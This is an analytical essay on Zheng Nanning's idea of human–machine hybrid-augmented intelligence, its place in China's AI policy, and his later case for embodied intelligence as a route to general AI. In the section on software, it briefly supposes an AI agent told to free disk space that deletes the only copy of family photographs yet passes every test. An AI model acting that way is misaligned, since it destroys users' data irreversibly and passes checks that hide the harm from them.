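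Less than two weeks after the plan came out, the Chinese Association of Automation set up a committee on hybrid intelligence at a meeting in Xi'an, with Xue as chair, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *The Specialty Committee of hybrid intelligence established in Xi’an* (2017). Microsoft Research helped organise the meeting, and one of the committee's deputy chairs was the chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company. The university's *First China Symposium on Cognitive Computing and Hybrid Intelligence held in Xi’an* (2018) reported that the national symposium drew more than 600 people from over 130 universities and institutes and 30 companies in 2018.

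The 2018 call also funded work at other universities. Yuzhu Guo's homepage at Beihang University in Beijing lists Guo as a participant in a ministry project, begun in January 2020, on the theory and methods of human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence. Tianjin University opened a joint laboratory for human–machine hybrid intelligence with the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, and linked the work to military–civilian integration.

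Xi'an Jiaotong University has the most prestigious of these institutions, the National Key Laboratory of Human-Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence. On 30 April 2025 the laboratory, Zheng's institute and the university's network centre launched a platform of AI agents for teachers and students. The platform uses open-source models for reasoning and writing, and closed-source models for specialised tasks, according to the university's *XJTU launches educational intelligent agent platform* (2025). At least in this product, a laboratory named after Zheng's idea builds on general-purpose models, with people as the users.

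The idea remained broad as the field grew. Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, counted crowdsourced design as human-in-the-loop learning, although a crowd that contributes drawings has little in common with a doctor who checks a doubtful diagnosis. The journal published another special issue, on human–machine augmented intelligence, in 2022. In its editorial, *Human-machine augmented intelligence*, Xue, Hu, Li and Junping Zhang of Fudan University kept Zheng's two categories but included brain–computer interfaces and aviation and driving simulators in the first. For the second, they accepted models that imitate either "the mechanism or function" of the brain, which is the looser reading of Zheng's Definition 2.

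The 2026 chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* makes the strongest claim for the approach, calling it in the abstract an "ultimate trustworthy" way to develop AI. The claim covers brain-inspired systems as well as those with a person in the loop, so human supervision alone can't justify it. Any defence of the human-in-the-loop systems also has to account for the experiments in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone. A machine that reasons like a person might be easier to understand, but that would need testing, and it wouldn't necessarily be trustworthy, since people aren't always trustworthy.

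### The language of AI Plus

In August 2025, the State Council set out the AI Plus initiative, China's main current policy for spreading AI through the economy, which runs to 2035. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, as translated by CSET, calls for faster adoption in virtually every industry and part of society, and for research on various approaches to AI.

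The opening passage of the State Council's AI Plus policy envisions an economy and society "characterized by human-machine collaboration, cross-boundary integration, and co-creation and sharing" (Geopolitechs' version, *China releases AI plus policy*). The phrase "human-machine collaboration" is poor evidence that Zheng's research theme shaped the policy, because the State Council had used almost the same three-part formula in its 2017 plan, in the part about the "smart economy" rather than the part about hybrid-augmented intelligence. There it described how people would work and what businesses would sell. Somebody who uses a chatbot to write invoices is collaborating with a machine in this sense, with no confidence score and no particular authority over how the system works.

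### How much of this was Zheng's doing?

Zheng certainly had some part in the AI 2.0 work, since Pan thanked him and seven other colleagues for conversations that had helped with his 2016 article. Six of the eight, including Zheng, later joined a 27-member committee under Pan that advised the government on AI. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* dates the committee's creation to 15 November 2017, four months after the plan, so Zheng's membership can't show that he helped draft the plan. But he was in a position to advise on the funding calls that followed.

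He also took part in setting priorities for a different fund, the National Natural Science Foundation. In *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and prospects", 2018), Wu Fei, Zheng, Pan and colleagues discussed which AI research the foundation should support over the following five years. Three of the 16 authors worked for the foundation.

The best evidence of influence on the plan is its wording. Intuitive reasoning, causal models, associative memory and knowledge evolution have no obvious connection with keeping a person in the loop, yet the State Council put them all under the same heading, as Zheng and his co-authors had done a few months earlier. In its 2018 call, the ministry also asked for research under conditions of "uncertainty, vulnerability and openness", the same three features of human life and its problems that the 2017 article gives as the reason machines can't completely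 replace people.

These matches make it likely that text from Zheng's group, or from a common source, reached the officials who wrote the documents, but they don't show who passed it on. Pan's article used the name "human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence" weeks before Zheng's survey appeared, and both the survey and the plan may have drawn on the same internal papers from the academy. The description of Pan's book credits him with "a pivotal role" in drafting the plan and doesn't mention Zheng, though it would have little reason to.

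The most plausible account is that Zheng and his co-authors supplied much of the content for one of five research directions in a framework that Pan led. This probably affected what Chinese laboratories were funded to study. It is much weaker evidence of what the State Council thought about general AI, since a government can fund a research theme without accepting its proponents' arguments.

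## His case that machines cannot fully replace people

Both halves of the 2017 proposal rest on the claim that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people. In outline, the argument for it has four steps:

1. Many of the problems people face are uncertain, vulnerable and open-ended.
2. Nobody can list in advance every condition an action depends on, or every consequence it will have.
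3. Machines exist to serve people, and people are the final judges of value.
4. So no machine can completely replace people, and AI needs either a person in the system or a built-in model of human thinking.

The first step of the argument differs slightly between the two abstracts of *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*. The English abstract describes human life as uncertain and vulnerable, and only the problems as open-ended. The Chinese abstract applies all three words to the "many problems" (许多问题) that people face. A problem is presumably vulnerable if a small change upsets its solution, whereas a life is vulnerable if a mistake can ruin it. The English wording therefore suggests a moral reason for caution as well as a technical one.

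The conclusion is modest in that machines could do 99% of all paid work without completely replacing people. But it is also very ambitious, because the Chinese abstract applies it to machines of any level of intelligence (任何智能程度), which would include superintelligent ones. The weaknesses of current machines can't establish a claim that broad, so the argument needs a reason that would still hold if machines became much better.

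The last step also supports one half of the proposal, keeping a person in the system, better than it supports the other half, building a model of human thinking into the machine. If no machine can replace people, a machine with such a model cannot replace them either.

### Watering a neighbour's plants

The second step combines two old problems in AI. The qualification problem, which the American computer scientist John McCarthy raised in the 1970s, is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all its indirect effects.

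Suppose a man asks a household robot to water his neighbour's plants while she is away. The robot can do this only if the key fits, the alarm is off, the water is running and the plants are real. There are always more conditions to add, and the difficulty of listing them all is called the qualification problem. Watering the plants may also have unintended effects, such as water leaking through the floor and staining the ceiling below, or the cat escaping through the open door. The difficulty of accounting for all such effects is called the ramification problem.

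A programmer who works with explicit rules can shorten the list with a catch-all condition, as McCarthy later proposed:

has key ∧ ¬abnormal → can enter.

The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has evidence to the contrary. The programmer then doesn't have to list every obstacle in the rule, but the program still needs a way to recognise obstacles.

The risks from rare obstacles also add up. If 200 independent obstacles each have a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If engineers foresee and deal with half of them, the risk is still nearly 10%.

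However, a human house-sitter can't list every condition and consequence either. She copes by noticing that something is wrong and working out what her neighbour would want. The second step of the argument therefore shows that a fixed plan isn't enough, but not that only people can improvise. Systems that learn from examples don't need a complete list either. A current language model, asked what could go wrong with the errand, can mention the cat even though nobody wrote a rule about cats.

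No test can cover every situation in advance, which is a good reason for a machine to be able to stop and ask. A sensible house-sitter would also phone the owner if the ceiling were leaking.

### What machines can't do and what they shouldn't decide

The argument contains an empirical claim, that machines will always lack some abilities people have, and a normative one, that people should judge what is valuable. Better machines could disprove the first claim but not the second. The word "replace" makes the two claims easy to confuse, because it can mean doing someone's work or taking over their role. A machine might predict a woman's vote perfectly and fill in her ballot, but the vote would no longer be her decision.

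Five months before the article appeared, Zheng said that AI should not replace people, without claiming that it cannot. "We need the AI that helps human beings rather than taking their place," he said in China Daily's *AI tech learning to learn in Xi'an* (2016). This suggests that he did not think it impossible for machines to take people's place.

### General AI in the 2017 article

Zheng and his co-authors describe general AI in terms of strength, extension and capability, and argue that combining existing AI methods won't produce it. A chess program illustrates what the first two terms probably mean. It has great strength because it beats every human player, but almost no extension because its skill doesn't carry over to card games or cooking. Capability is probably what a system can do for itself, such as recognising a new kind of problem and learning to solve it.

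Their doubt about combining methods makes sense given the second step of the argument. Most methods of the time worked on tasks that people had already defined with rules, labelled examples or a score. Combining a chess program with a translation program gives a system that can do both, but it still can't learn bridge.

Today's language models are each built around a large network that learned many skills together, so Zheng and his co-authors were right that general ability would not come from adding specialist programs one by one. But the models' developers relied heavily on existing methods, including neural networks and reinforcement learning. The main new ingredient, a network design called the transformer, appeared in June 2017, four months after the article. If training a new kind of network on a vast scale with mostly familiar techniques counts as "combining existing methods", that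 approach has gone much further than the article suggests.

### The three challenges of 2016

In his 2016 interview with China Daily, Zheng said the first challenge was for machines to learn without human teachers. He said people master new things by reasoning from what they already know, whereas an AI system had to start "from the very beginning" with each new skill. He wanted machines to draw "richer inferences from a very small amount of training data".

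The second challenge was to perceive and understand the world as people do. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol six months earlier, but Zheng thought finding good moves in Go was much easier than forming an accurate picture of the world. He expected machines to need "decades or even longer" to close the gap with people. Closing it, he said, would prove that AI's long-standing problems with planning and reasoning could be solved.

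He also wanted AI to work with incomplete information and to be robust, meaning that it should cope with users' errors, mistakes in its own model and objects its designers had left out of the model. This is the practical side of the qualification problem, and here he treated it as an engineering problem. Five months later, the same difficulty was part of his argument that no machine could fully replace people.

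The third challenge, which he called the toughest, was to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situation and behaviour.

ChinaTalk's profile of Zheng generously credits AI with progress on the second challenge as well as the first. It says it is hard to know exactly what human-like perception would require, but takes systems that can pick out any object in any scene as a sign that AI is on the way there. Zheng asked for more than picking out objects, however. For example, a system can correctly label a cat and an open door without recognizing that the cat is about to go through the door.

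### What he has said since April 2025

Zheng continued to work on AI education after his lecture to the Politburo. He leads the AI part of the education ministry's 101 Plan, which brought universities, research institutes and companies together to design a curriculum, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025). The university listed his undergraduate course that autumn as "the scientific understanding of AI". The name suggests an interest in how the technology works, but it doesn't show whether he expects AI to equal people.

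A lecture Zheng gave on 2 July 2026 is far more informative. He spoke at the China Executive Leadership Academy in Pudong, Shanghai, where the Party trains officials. Yu Yan's report for The Paper, *郑南宁院士谈具身智能* (2026) ("Academician Zheng Nanning on embodied intelligence"), describes the lecture in detail.

He told the audience that today's mainstream AI does some tasks better than people but lacks generality (通用性) and has great difficulty learning by itself across different fields. *Tongyong*, the word for "general" in the Chinese term for general AI, is ambiguous, but the context here makes it clearer than usual. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is already general-purpose, so Zheng must have meant more. His test seems to be whether a system can teach itself in a new field, which is demanding but doesn't require matching people at everything.

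He explained language models as functions that turn an input into an output. Developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, by adjusting it to reduce

−Σ log p(next word | earlier words).

For example, suppose a text reads "She dropped the glass and it broke." If the model gave "broke" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22, but at 0.1 it is 2.30. Over billions of sentences, a model that has learned which things break will predict better than one that hasn't. Zheng said that accurate prediction therefore requires a model to learn grammar, meaning, knowledge and patterns of reasoning, and that in doing so the model gradually approaches the real structure behind language.

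But he maintained that such a system doesn't understand the world as people do. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the training method. The formula specifies which outputs training rewards, but not how the network computes them. For example, the most reliable way to predict the last line of a long calculation is to do the calculation. If models approach the structure behind language, as Zheng said, some of what they learn could reasonably count as understanding.

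Zheng also pointed to hallucinations, the fluent but false or invented statements that models sometimes produce. He attributed them to models' reliance on statistical correlation and their lack of structured knowledge, especially causal reasoning. He acknowledged that some models now check their own work, but warned that a hallucination can lead a long conversation or a complex plan astray and make an AI agent act wrongly. The danger grows with the length of the task. If each step of a 50-step plan has a 99% chance of being right, and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole plan has only about a 61% chance of being right.

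He listed other differences between machines and people, including common sense, emotion, imagination, cooperation and complex movement. He said that people usually take in a picture as a whole and then look at the details, whereas machines start from pixels and patterns.

### Mathematics, software and learning from examples

Results in mathematics are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the empirical claim. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, from that year's Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known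 solutions, the nine conjectures that a language model settled for Khaitan and his co-authors in 2026 had still been open.

Hallucination didn't stop AlphaProof, because Lean rejects invalid steps, however convincing they sound. AlphaProof's success also counts against any claim that machines can't search enormous numbers of possibilities effectively. Lean's rules determine whether a step is valid, but not which of the countless valid steps are useful. Zheng and his co-authors wanted machine intuition to make that choice well.

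Zheng could reply that mathematics is a special case. In his 2026 lecture he traced narrow AI back to Aristotle's syllogisms, in which anyone who accepts the premises and follows the rules must accept the conclusion. He said this is possible because the setting is closed, with known premises and explicit rules. A proof in Lean has such a setting, but watering a neighbour's plants has no complete list of premises, and no program can certify that the errand went well.

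Software lies somewhere in between. The best models often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they have to interpret vague requests and deal with faults nobody mentioned, so they already cope with conditions that nobody listed. They can also run the program, read the error message and try again, which makes the job easier than most work outside a computer. But tests cover only what someone thought to check. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of the family photographs and still pass every test of available space.

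Machines can also learn from a few examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave the model GPT-3 arithmetic problems in ordinary text. It got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no examples and 80.4% when the text included several solved ones. They did not retrain the model between the two tests.

This answers Zheng's 2016 complaint that AI had to start from scratch with each new skill. But GPT-3 may not have learned to add from the examples. It was trained on far more text than any person could read, probably including a lot of arithmetic, so the examples may mostly have prompted it to use a skill it already had. People also draw on what they already know, as Zheng pointed out, but they need much less experience to learn it.

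Models have also learned to reason about advanced mathematics while they still perform poorly at ordinary physical tasks. This differs from the order Zheng suggested in his interview, where he presented human-like perception as the way to show that machines could plan and reason.

### Where machines are still unreliable

Physical work is the clearest case. In his 2026 lecture, Zheng said that climbing, swimming and dancing all require intuitive judgment. Robots already perform rehearsed dances, so the hard part is probably adapting to a slippery floor or a clumsy partner. Otherwise very good machines also handle unusual events poorly. For example, driverless taxis added to the congestion when San Francisco's traffic lights failed.

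Machines are also unreliable at judging what they can do. Khaitan and his co-authors tested a model that predicted it would settle about six times as many conjectures as it did. Such errors matter more in a hospital or on a building site than in mathematics, where a failed proof usually wastes only time.

These weaknesses support Zheng's caution about using AI in open-ended situations today. But a list of current failures can show only that machines haven't replaced people yet, so it doesn't establish a limit that would hold however intelligent machines become. Some of the weaknesses he listed in 2016 have already disappeared or become much harder to defend as claims about AI.

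### People as the judges of value

None of these results affects the claim that people should judge value. Lean can verify that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but it cannot determine whether the proof was worth finding. The proof was an achievement, rather than 17 million lines of valid but pointless deductions, because mathematicians had wanted one since 1859.

However, people can be the final judges of value either by setting the standard, so that a decision is good if it serves what they care about, or by making the decision themselves. Suppose the robot in the neighbour's flat can save either her fern or her grandmother's rug from a leak. If it correctly predicts that she would rather save the rug, and saves it, it makes the right choice by her standard without asking her. A very capable machine could in principle make all her decisions well in this way.

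The third step of the 2017 argument supports the first meaning more clearly than the second. If machines exist to serve people, success should depend on what people value. Showing that people must also make the decisions takes a further premise, for example that predictions of what they want will sometimes be wrong, or that being able to choose matters to them even when a machine would choose better. People also often discover what they want only when they have to decide, so there may be nothing definite for the machine to predict.

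The normative claim is most plausible if it lets people delegate as much as they like, as long as they can take the decision back. Otherwise it faces the objection that people hand over such decisions all the time. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to proceed during an operation, for example, and few people would want it otherwise. But the patient chose the surgeon and can refuse the next operation.

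Saying that people are the final judges also leaves unclear whose judgment counts when they disagree. The neighbour values her rug, the man downstairs values his dry ceiling, and the person who gave the robot its orders may care about neither.

The way another Chinese roboticist, Xu Yangsheng, defends human uniqueness shows how unusual Zheng's position is. Xu is president of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and belongs to the same academy of engineering as Zheng. In a June 2026 Xinhua profile, he called intuition the highest form of human intelligence, giving the example of a basketball player who decides to shoot at the moment of catching the ball. He thinks intuition will be hard for AI to copy because AI always relies on existing data, whereas people look ahead.

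Zheng can't use that defence, since in 2017 he and his co-authors set out to build intuition into machines. The defence also looks weak now that a model has settled open conjectures. Xu's second reason was that AI shouldn't take away the pleasure of cooking or writing calligraphy, although robots in his laboratory already write calligraphy. This reason doesn't depend on what machines can do, because people who cook for pleasure lose that pleasure if a machine cooks for them, however good the food is.

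### Hype, danger and self-awareness

Zheng has warned about both the dangers of AI and the way people talk about it. In 2016 he called AI research a "double-edged sword" and told China Daily that people must ensure "increasingly powerful AI systems remain completely under human control". He also mentioned harm to society and "profound ethical issues", but did not name specific issues. He expected AI systems to become more powerful, so his demand for complete control suggests that he was worried about more than their limitations, which progress would fix.

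Zheng warned scientists against both hyping and belittling AI and, according to ChinaTalk, against shifting the goalposts whenever it succeeds at something. He had seen an earlier boom when he went to Japan in 1981, during what he called an "upsurge" in the field. The "fifth-generation" computer project, which Pan later cited as a failure, began there the following year. In his 2026 lecture, Zheng complained that investors' "packaging" had led people to equate embodied intelligence with humanoid robots, and said that a machine should be judged by whether it solves a real problem rather than by how it looks in a demonstration.

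Zheng has mostly followed his own advice against changing the standard as machines improve. He was already asking for human-like understanding in 2016, before language models succeeded. But his list of missing abilities has grown vaguer. A test can show whether a machine can learn from ten examples, but it is much harder to say what would convince him that a machine understands the world as a person does.

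In a February 2018 interview, Zheng Nanning said that AI rests on "big data and excellent computational capability", which universities struggle to provide without help from companies (Hou and Zheng, 2018, *Enterprise and education must combine to nurture sector's development*). (The second reporter is Zheng Jinqiang.) He admitted that businesses were far ahead of universities in many areas and said that he read papers by scientists connected with Google and Facebook. He wanted machines that could learn from very little data, but he knew that current progress depended on having a lot.

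In the same interview, Hou and Zheng describe him as one of 19 academicians who proposed the national AI plan of July 2017. This is better evidence of his involvement than his later seat on the advisory committee, though it does not show that he helped write the plan's text.

In 2016, Zheng treated machine self-awareness as a research goal. He presented it as the hardest part of human-like intelligence to achieve and called the search for it a "fascinating exploration" for scientists and philosophers. He also hoped that linking machines to human brains would increase people's abilities and let the machines "be inspired". His warning about control came next, but it applied to powerful AI in general, and he didn't say that self-awareness would make a machine more dangerous. ChinaTalk makes that connection, and hopes that researchers such as Zheng will think about the risks before machines become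 self-aware.

The third challenge also combines reflection with feeling, and machines may gain one without the other. Many models now reflect on their behaviour in a practical sense, by reviewing their plans and finding mistakes, but this does not show whether they feel anything. In 2026 Zheng said that a machine can give an answer that seems emotional without having any real inner experience. He also said that people should see intelligent machines as individuals with their own patterns of behaviour, and not only as engineered products. He seems to have meant that scientists should study how machines behave in their surroundings, much as biologists study animals, and not that people should treat them as conscious.

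Zheng appears never to have given a date for general AI. He came closest in 2016, when he said "decades or even longer" about understanding the world. Taken literally, that means 2036 at the earliest. He was less definite than Pan, who wrote a few months later that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. In his 2026 lecture, Zheng discussed what current systems lack rather than how long it would take to supply it. By then he had also proposed building more general machines by having them learn through physical interaction with the world.

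## The 2025 paper on embodied intelligence as a route to general AI

In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how machines might become more general by acting in the physical world. All five authors work at Zheng's institute in Xi'an. They submitted the article to 中国工程科学, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, on 10 July 2025, eleven weeks after Zheng's Politburo lecture. The academy funded the work through a consulting project on strategy for generative AI and embodied intelligence. The project number begins with 2024, so Zheng was probably already working on the subject before the lecture.

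The article begins by defining the goal of AI as making machines "think and act like humans" and, above all, deal with a complex and uncertain physical world. In 2017 Zheng and his co-authors had written of machines that learn and think like people, so "act" is new. The Chinese abstract calls embodied intelligence "one of the key paths" (关键路径之一) to this goal, while the English abstract calls it "a dominant way", which is stronger. The Chinese wording is the better guide because the introduction repeats it.

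### Why a machine might need a body

Zheng and his colleagues call a machine embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and learns from what happens, so the term covers driverless cars as well as humanoid robots. They describe a loop of perception, cognition, decision and action. Sensors record the state of the surroundings, the system interprets it and chooses what to do, and motors carry out the choice. The sensors then record how the action changed the surroundings.

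They contrast this with the usual way of training large models, which is to train a network on a huge amount of unlabelled data and then adjust it with a small number of labelled examples. Zheng and colleagues call such data static, because the model can't affect it. They claim that the resulting systems transfer poorly to new settings and work only in simple environments with tight constraints and few objects. Their source is the 2017 article on hybrid-augmented intelligence, which is older than the transformer design behind today's language models and so is weak evidence of what those models can do.

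There is a better argument for their view. Suppose a robot learns to carry a tray by copying recordings of skilled waiters. The waiters rarely stumble, so the recordings don't show how to recover. If the robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps, and gets every step after its first slip wrong, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average. If it had learned to recover within one step, the average would be about one.

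Zheng's group ran into this problem in 2017, when its driving network had too few examples of cars pointing off course. But the team solved it by altering recorded images to improve its static data, rather than through practice on the road.

A machine can react to its surroundings without learning from them. For example, a robot with a fixed network can see a cup slipping and tighten its grip, without getting any better at gripping cups. Zheng and his colleagues want a machine that also learns as it works, but their case for learning is weaker than their case for reacting. Any machine that handles objects has to react to them, but it could do its learning beforehand.

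### A robot and a carton of unknown weight

The loop uses four kinds of AI. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, including what people will do. Representation learning turns raw sensor signals into short, useful descriptions. Causal reasoning identifies which actions produce which effects, and generative AI interprets instructions and helps with planning.

Suppose a warehouse worker asks a robot to put a sealed carton on a high shelf. A language model identifies which carton and shelf the worker means. Representation learning reduces the millions of pixel values from the robot's camera to something like "closed carton, 40 cm wide, on the floor", but the camera can't show how heavy the carton is.

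Zheng and colleagues require the system to predict the outcome before it acts, which is the world model's job. Say, with invented numbers, that 30% of such cartons are heavy. A quick lift with one arm is worth 10 points if the carton is light, but −50 if it is heavy, because the robot drops it. A slow lift with both arms is worth 6 points either way. The expected values are

one arm: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8
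two arms: 6.

The robot should therefore use both arms, unless it can find out more. It can do this by tilting the carton slightly. Suppose that heavy cartons resist 95% of the time and light ones only 5% of the time. If this carton tilts easily,

P(heavy | tilts easily) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02,

and the value of the one-arm lift rises to about 8.7. A carton will tilt easily 68% of the time, so testing first raises the average value from 6 to about 7.8. The test is worth making if it costs less than 1.8 points of time and effort. A model that could only look at photographs of cartons would never have this option.

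The robot needs causal reasoning if the carton resists. The carton may be heavy, or spilled glue may be holding it to the floor. Watching it for longer wouldn't show which, but a push from the side could, since a heavy carton will slide if the robot pushes hard enough.

After the lift, the robot compares the result with its prediction. If cartons from one supplier are repeatedly heavier than expected, it should raise its weight estimate for that supplier's cartons. Zheng and his colleagues mean this kind of learning when they write of machines that "evolve".

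The 2025 paper proposes that robots do much of their early learning in simulation, where mistakes such as dropping cartons cause no damage. It acknowledges that simulators still handle complicated objects and physical contact badly, so a robot that can lift a carton in simulation may fail with a real one. It calls the transfer from virtual to real surroundings an indispensable part of the design.

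### The three-domain model

Zheng and his colleagues expect today's large models to give way to an "information–physical–cognitive" model, which would join three domains in one system. The information domain contains what the machine perceives, the physical domain contains its actions, and the cognitive domain contains its reasoning and understanding. The researchers say that language models, including those that also process images, remain within the information domain.

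For the robot in the warehouse, the instruction and the camera image are information, the conclusion that the carton is heavy is cognition, and the force in each arm is physical. If separate programs handle these, one may send another only a signal that the lift failed. In a joint model, what the robot senses through its arms could directly change its estimate of what it is holding and its plan for carrying out the request.

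Zheng and colleagues describe how engineers had been moving in this direction for some time. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, kept the parts separate. A language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be, another network estimated the chance that the skill would work, and SayCan multiplied the two. For a spilled drink, the language model might score "fetch the vacuum cleaner" at 0.6 and "fetch a sponge" at 0.3. If the robot has a 10% chance of successfully fetching the vacuum cleaner and a 90% chance of successfully fetching the sponge, the combined scores are 0.06 and 0.27, so it fetches the sponge. Google's RT-2, from 2023, used a single network to turn images and language into movements.

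It is hard to see what is new about the three-domain model, because RT-2 already perceived, reasoned in words about which tool to use, and acted. Zheng and his colleagues don't specify a network design, a training method or a test that would distinguish their model from systems like RT-2, and they report no experiments with it. They describe the model as still evolving, and it is best understood as a direction for research.

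The 2025 paper says that the model should combine data with physical laws and human ways of thinking. If engineers have to build in those laws and ways of thinking, the proposal continues the brain-inspired half of the 2017 article, but if the model can learn them from enough examples, it is close to what robot companies were already attempting.

### The sentence on general AI

The article mentions general AI in only one sentence, which describes combining embodied intelligence with generative AI, including language models and three-domain models, as "one of the effective routes to general AI" (迈向通用AI的有效途径之一).

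In this sentence, the full Chinese term more likely means "artificial general intelligence" than "general-purpose AI". Language models were already general-purpose by 2025, so there would be little point in looking for a route from them to general-purpose AI. In a note in *China's Embodied AI*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) go too far in maintaining that the term is used universally to translate "artificial general intelligence" and carries the same meaning. Chinese officials have also used it for contests that companies entered with existing products.

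Zheng and his colleagues give no definition, threshold or date, so it is unclear how much stronger they mean. The words "one of" allow for other routes. The sentences after the claim describe practical benefits, such as robots that cope better with unfamiliar surroundings and work more efficiently with people.

Even so, the 2025 paper addresses the possibility of general AI more clearly than anything in the 2017 article. It treats general AI as something engineers can approach using methods they already have in part. It leaves open whether they would reach it, and whether people would welcome a machine that did everything they do.

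### The 2023 talk

Zheng had linked embodiment with general AI before. According to ChinaTalk, he gave a talk on "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence" in 2023. *How Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence Shape the Future of Autonomous Driving*, an online article by Data Thinking Notes, summarizes what appears to be the same talk. That site condenses other people's material, so the wording may not be Zheng's, but several of the ideas are recognizably his.

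In this summary, AI has four stages. Engineers first wrote down experts' rules, then chose which features of the data a program should learn from, and then let deep neural networks learn from raw data and labels. In the fourth stage, general AI, people would give a machine tasks and goals, and it would perceive, understand and learn as a human does, be self-aware, and adapt to new situations. Today's AI agents meet part of this description, since they accept a goal and work out the steps themselves, but self-awareness is much harder to achieve and to measure.

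The talk also returned to the problems of listing every condition and every consequence of an action. It described an experiment in which a child of eighteen months helped an adult open a cabinet without being asked. To do the same, a robot would have to notice what the adult was trying to do, know that it could help, and start without an instruction. (A robot that helps without being asked also has to know when its help isn't wanted.)

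Zheng still gave people a part in the machine's learning. According to Data Thinking Notes, he objected that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves people out, and proposed that they guide machines through demonstrations, shared decisions and interactive training, which involves teaching the machine more than checking its work.

Zheng also recommended simulation, because testing self-driving cars sufficiently on real roads would take years. According to the summary, they would need 440 million kilometres of testing to match human drivers' death rate. One can derive this figure by assuming a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at which a car would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death. Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in about sixteen months at its late-2026 rate of 50 million miles every three months.

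### What changed after 2017

The 2025 article keeps much of the earlier programme under newer names, but the person has a different job.

| | 2017 article | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Machines that learn and think like people | Machines that think and act like people |
| General AI | Combining existing methods won't produce it | Joining generative and embodied AI is one effective route |
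| Model of the surroundings | Cognitive map | World model |
| Causes | Causal models of objects and people | Causal reasoning from observation and experiment |
| New knowledge | "Knowledge evolution" | Continual learning through interaction |
| The person's main job | Judging results the machine is unsure about | Setting the task |

In Zheng and colleagues' account of how people work with a robot, a person states what is needed in words or pictures, the model interprets the request and decides what to do, and the robot acts. The machine doesn't compute a confidence score or refer doubtful cases to anyone. Zheng and colleagues do mention human correction as a way to adapt robots trained in simulation, and they expect surgical robots to assist doctors. But the term "hybrid-augmented intelligence" appears only in the reference list, in the title of the 2017 article.

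Zheng and his colleagues also don't repeat his earlier claim that machines can never completely replace people. The omission is weak evidence that he gave it up, because they were writing about an industry in which China wanted to lead, and such an article has little room to discuss the limits of machines in principle. A year later he was still telling officials that AI lacked real understanding.

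Zheng's assessment of neural networks had changed by 2025. In 2017 he and his co-authors had looked to components modelled on the brain for reasoning. In the 2025 article, he and his colleagues credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning that emerged spontaneously from "pure deep learning", and describe GPT-4's step-by-step answers as a leap from fitting data to logical reasoning. They thus accept that a machine can acquire reasoning from large-scale training. They still hold that large models lack a causal understanding of how perception, knowledge and behaviour are connected, and they expect physical interaction to help supply one.

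### Other Chinese scientists on embodiment

Many others shared Zheng's view. Hannas and colleagues collected statements by leading Chinese scientists and found broad agreement, in principle, that embodiment should have a major role in AI. Their collection does not include Zheng. Their report mentions his university only as one of eight planning a degree in embodied intelligence, and it is not among the twelve Chinese institutions that published the most papers on the subject.

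The scientists disagree about how necessary a body is. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University consider the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck for AGI. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin suggest that embodiment might belong in the definition of AGI.

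Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, instead names three possible paths: models trained on big data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice-minister of science, also favours several approaches, including human–machine hybrid intelligence. Zheng calls embodied intelligence "one of the effective routes", which puts him closer to Huang and Wu than to Tan. Wu's hybrid approach is very similar to Zheng's best-known idea, but curiously Wu, and not Zheng, presented it as a way to develop general AI.

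Zheng's position was also close to government policy by then. Beijing's city government had promoted embodied intelligence since May 2023, and a national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems on a scale whose top level, G5, is AGI. In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the national work report for the first time, which Zheng and his colleagues cite as proof of official support. It is unclear from the 2025 article alone whether Zheng was leading or following policy, although his group had been building machines that move and see for more than twenty years.

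Hannas and colleagues also caution that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI, and that much of the Chinese research may simply produce more useful robots. Better robots would be a success under most of the Chinese plans they list, which set targets for products, factories and companies.

### Evidence from robots and driverless cars

Existing robots and driverless cars provide a partial test of the claim that models trained on static data cannot cope with the physical world. Google DeepMind made its first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by further training a general-purpose Gemini model to produce robot movements.

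The article recommends this kind of combination of generative and embodied AI. The general model supplied knowledge of objects and language, and the robot data connected that knowledge to motion.

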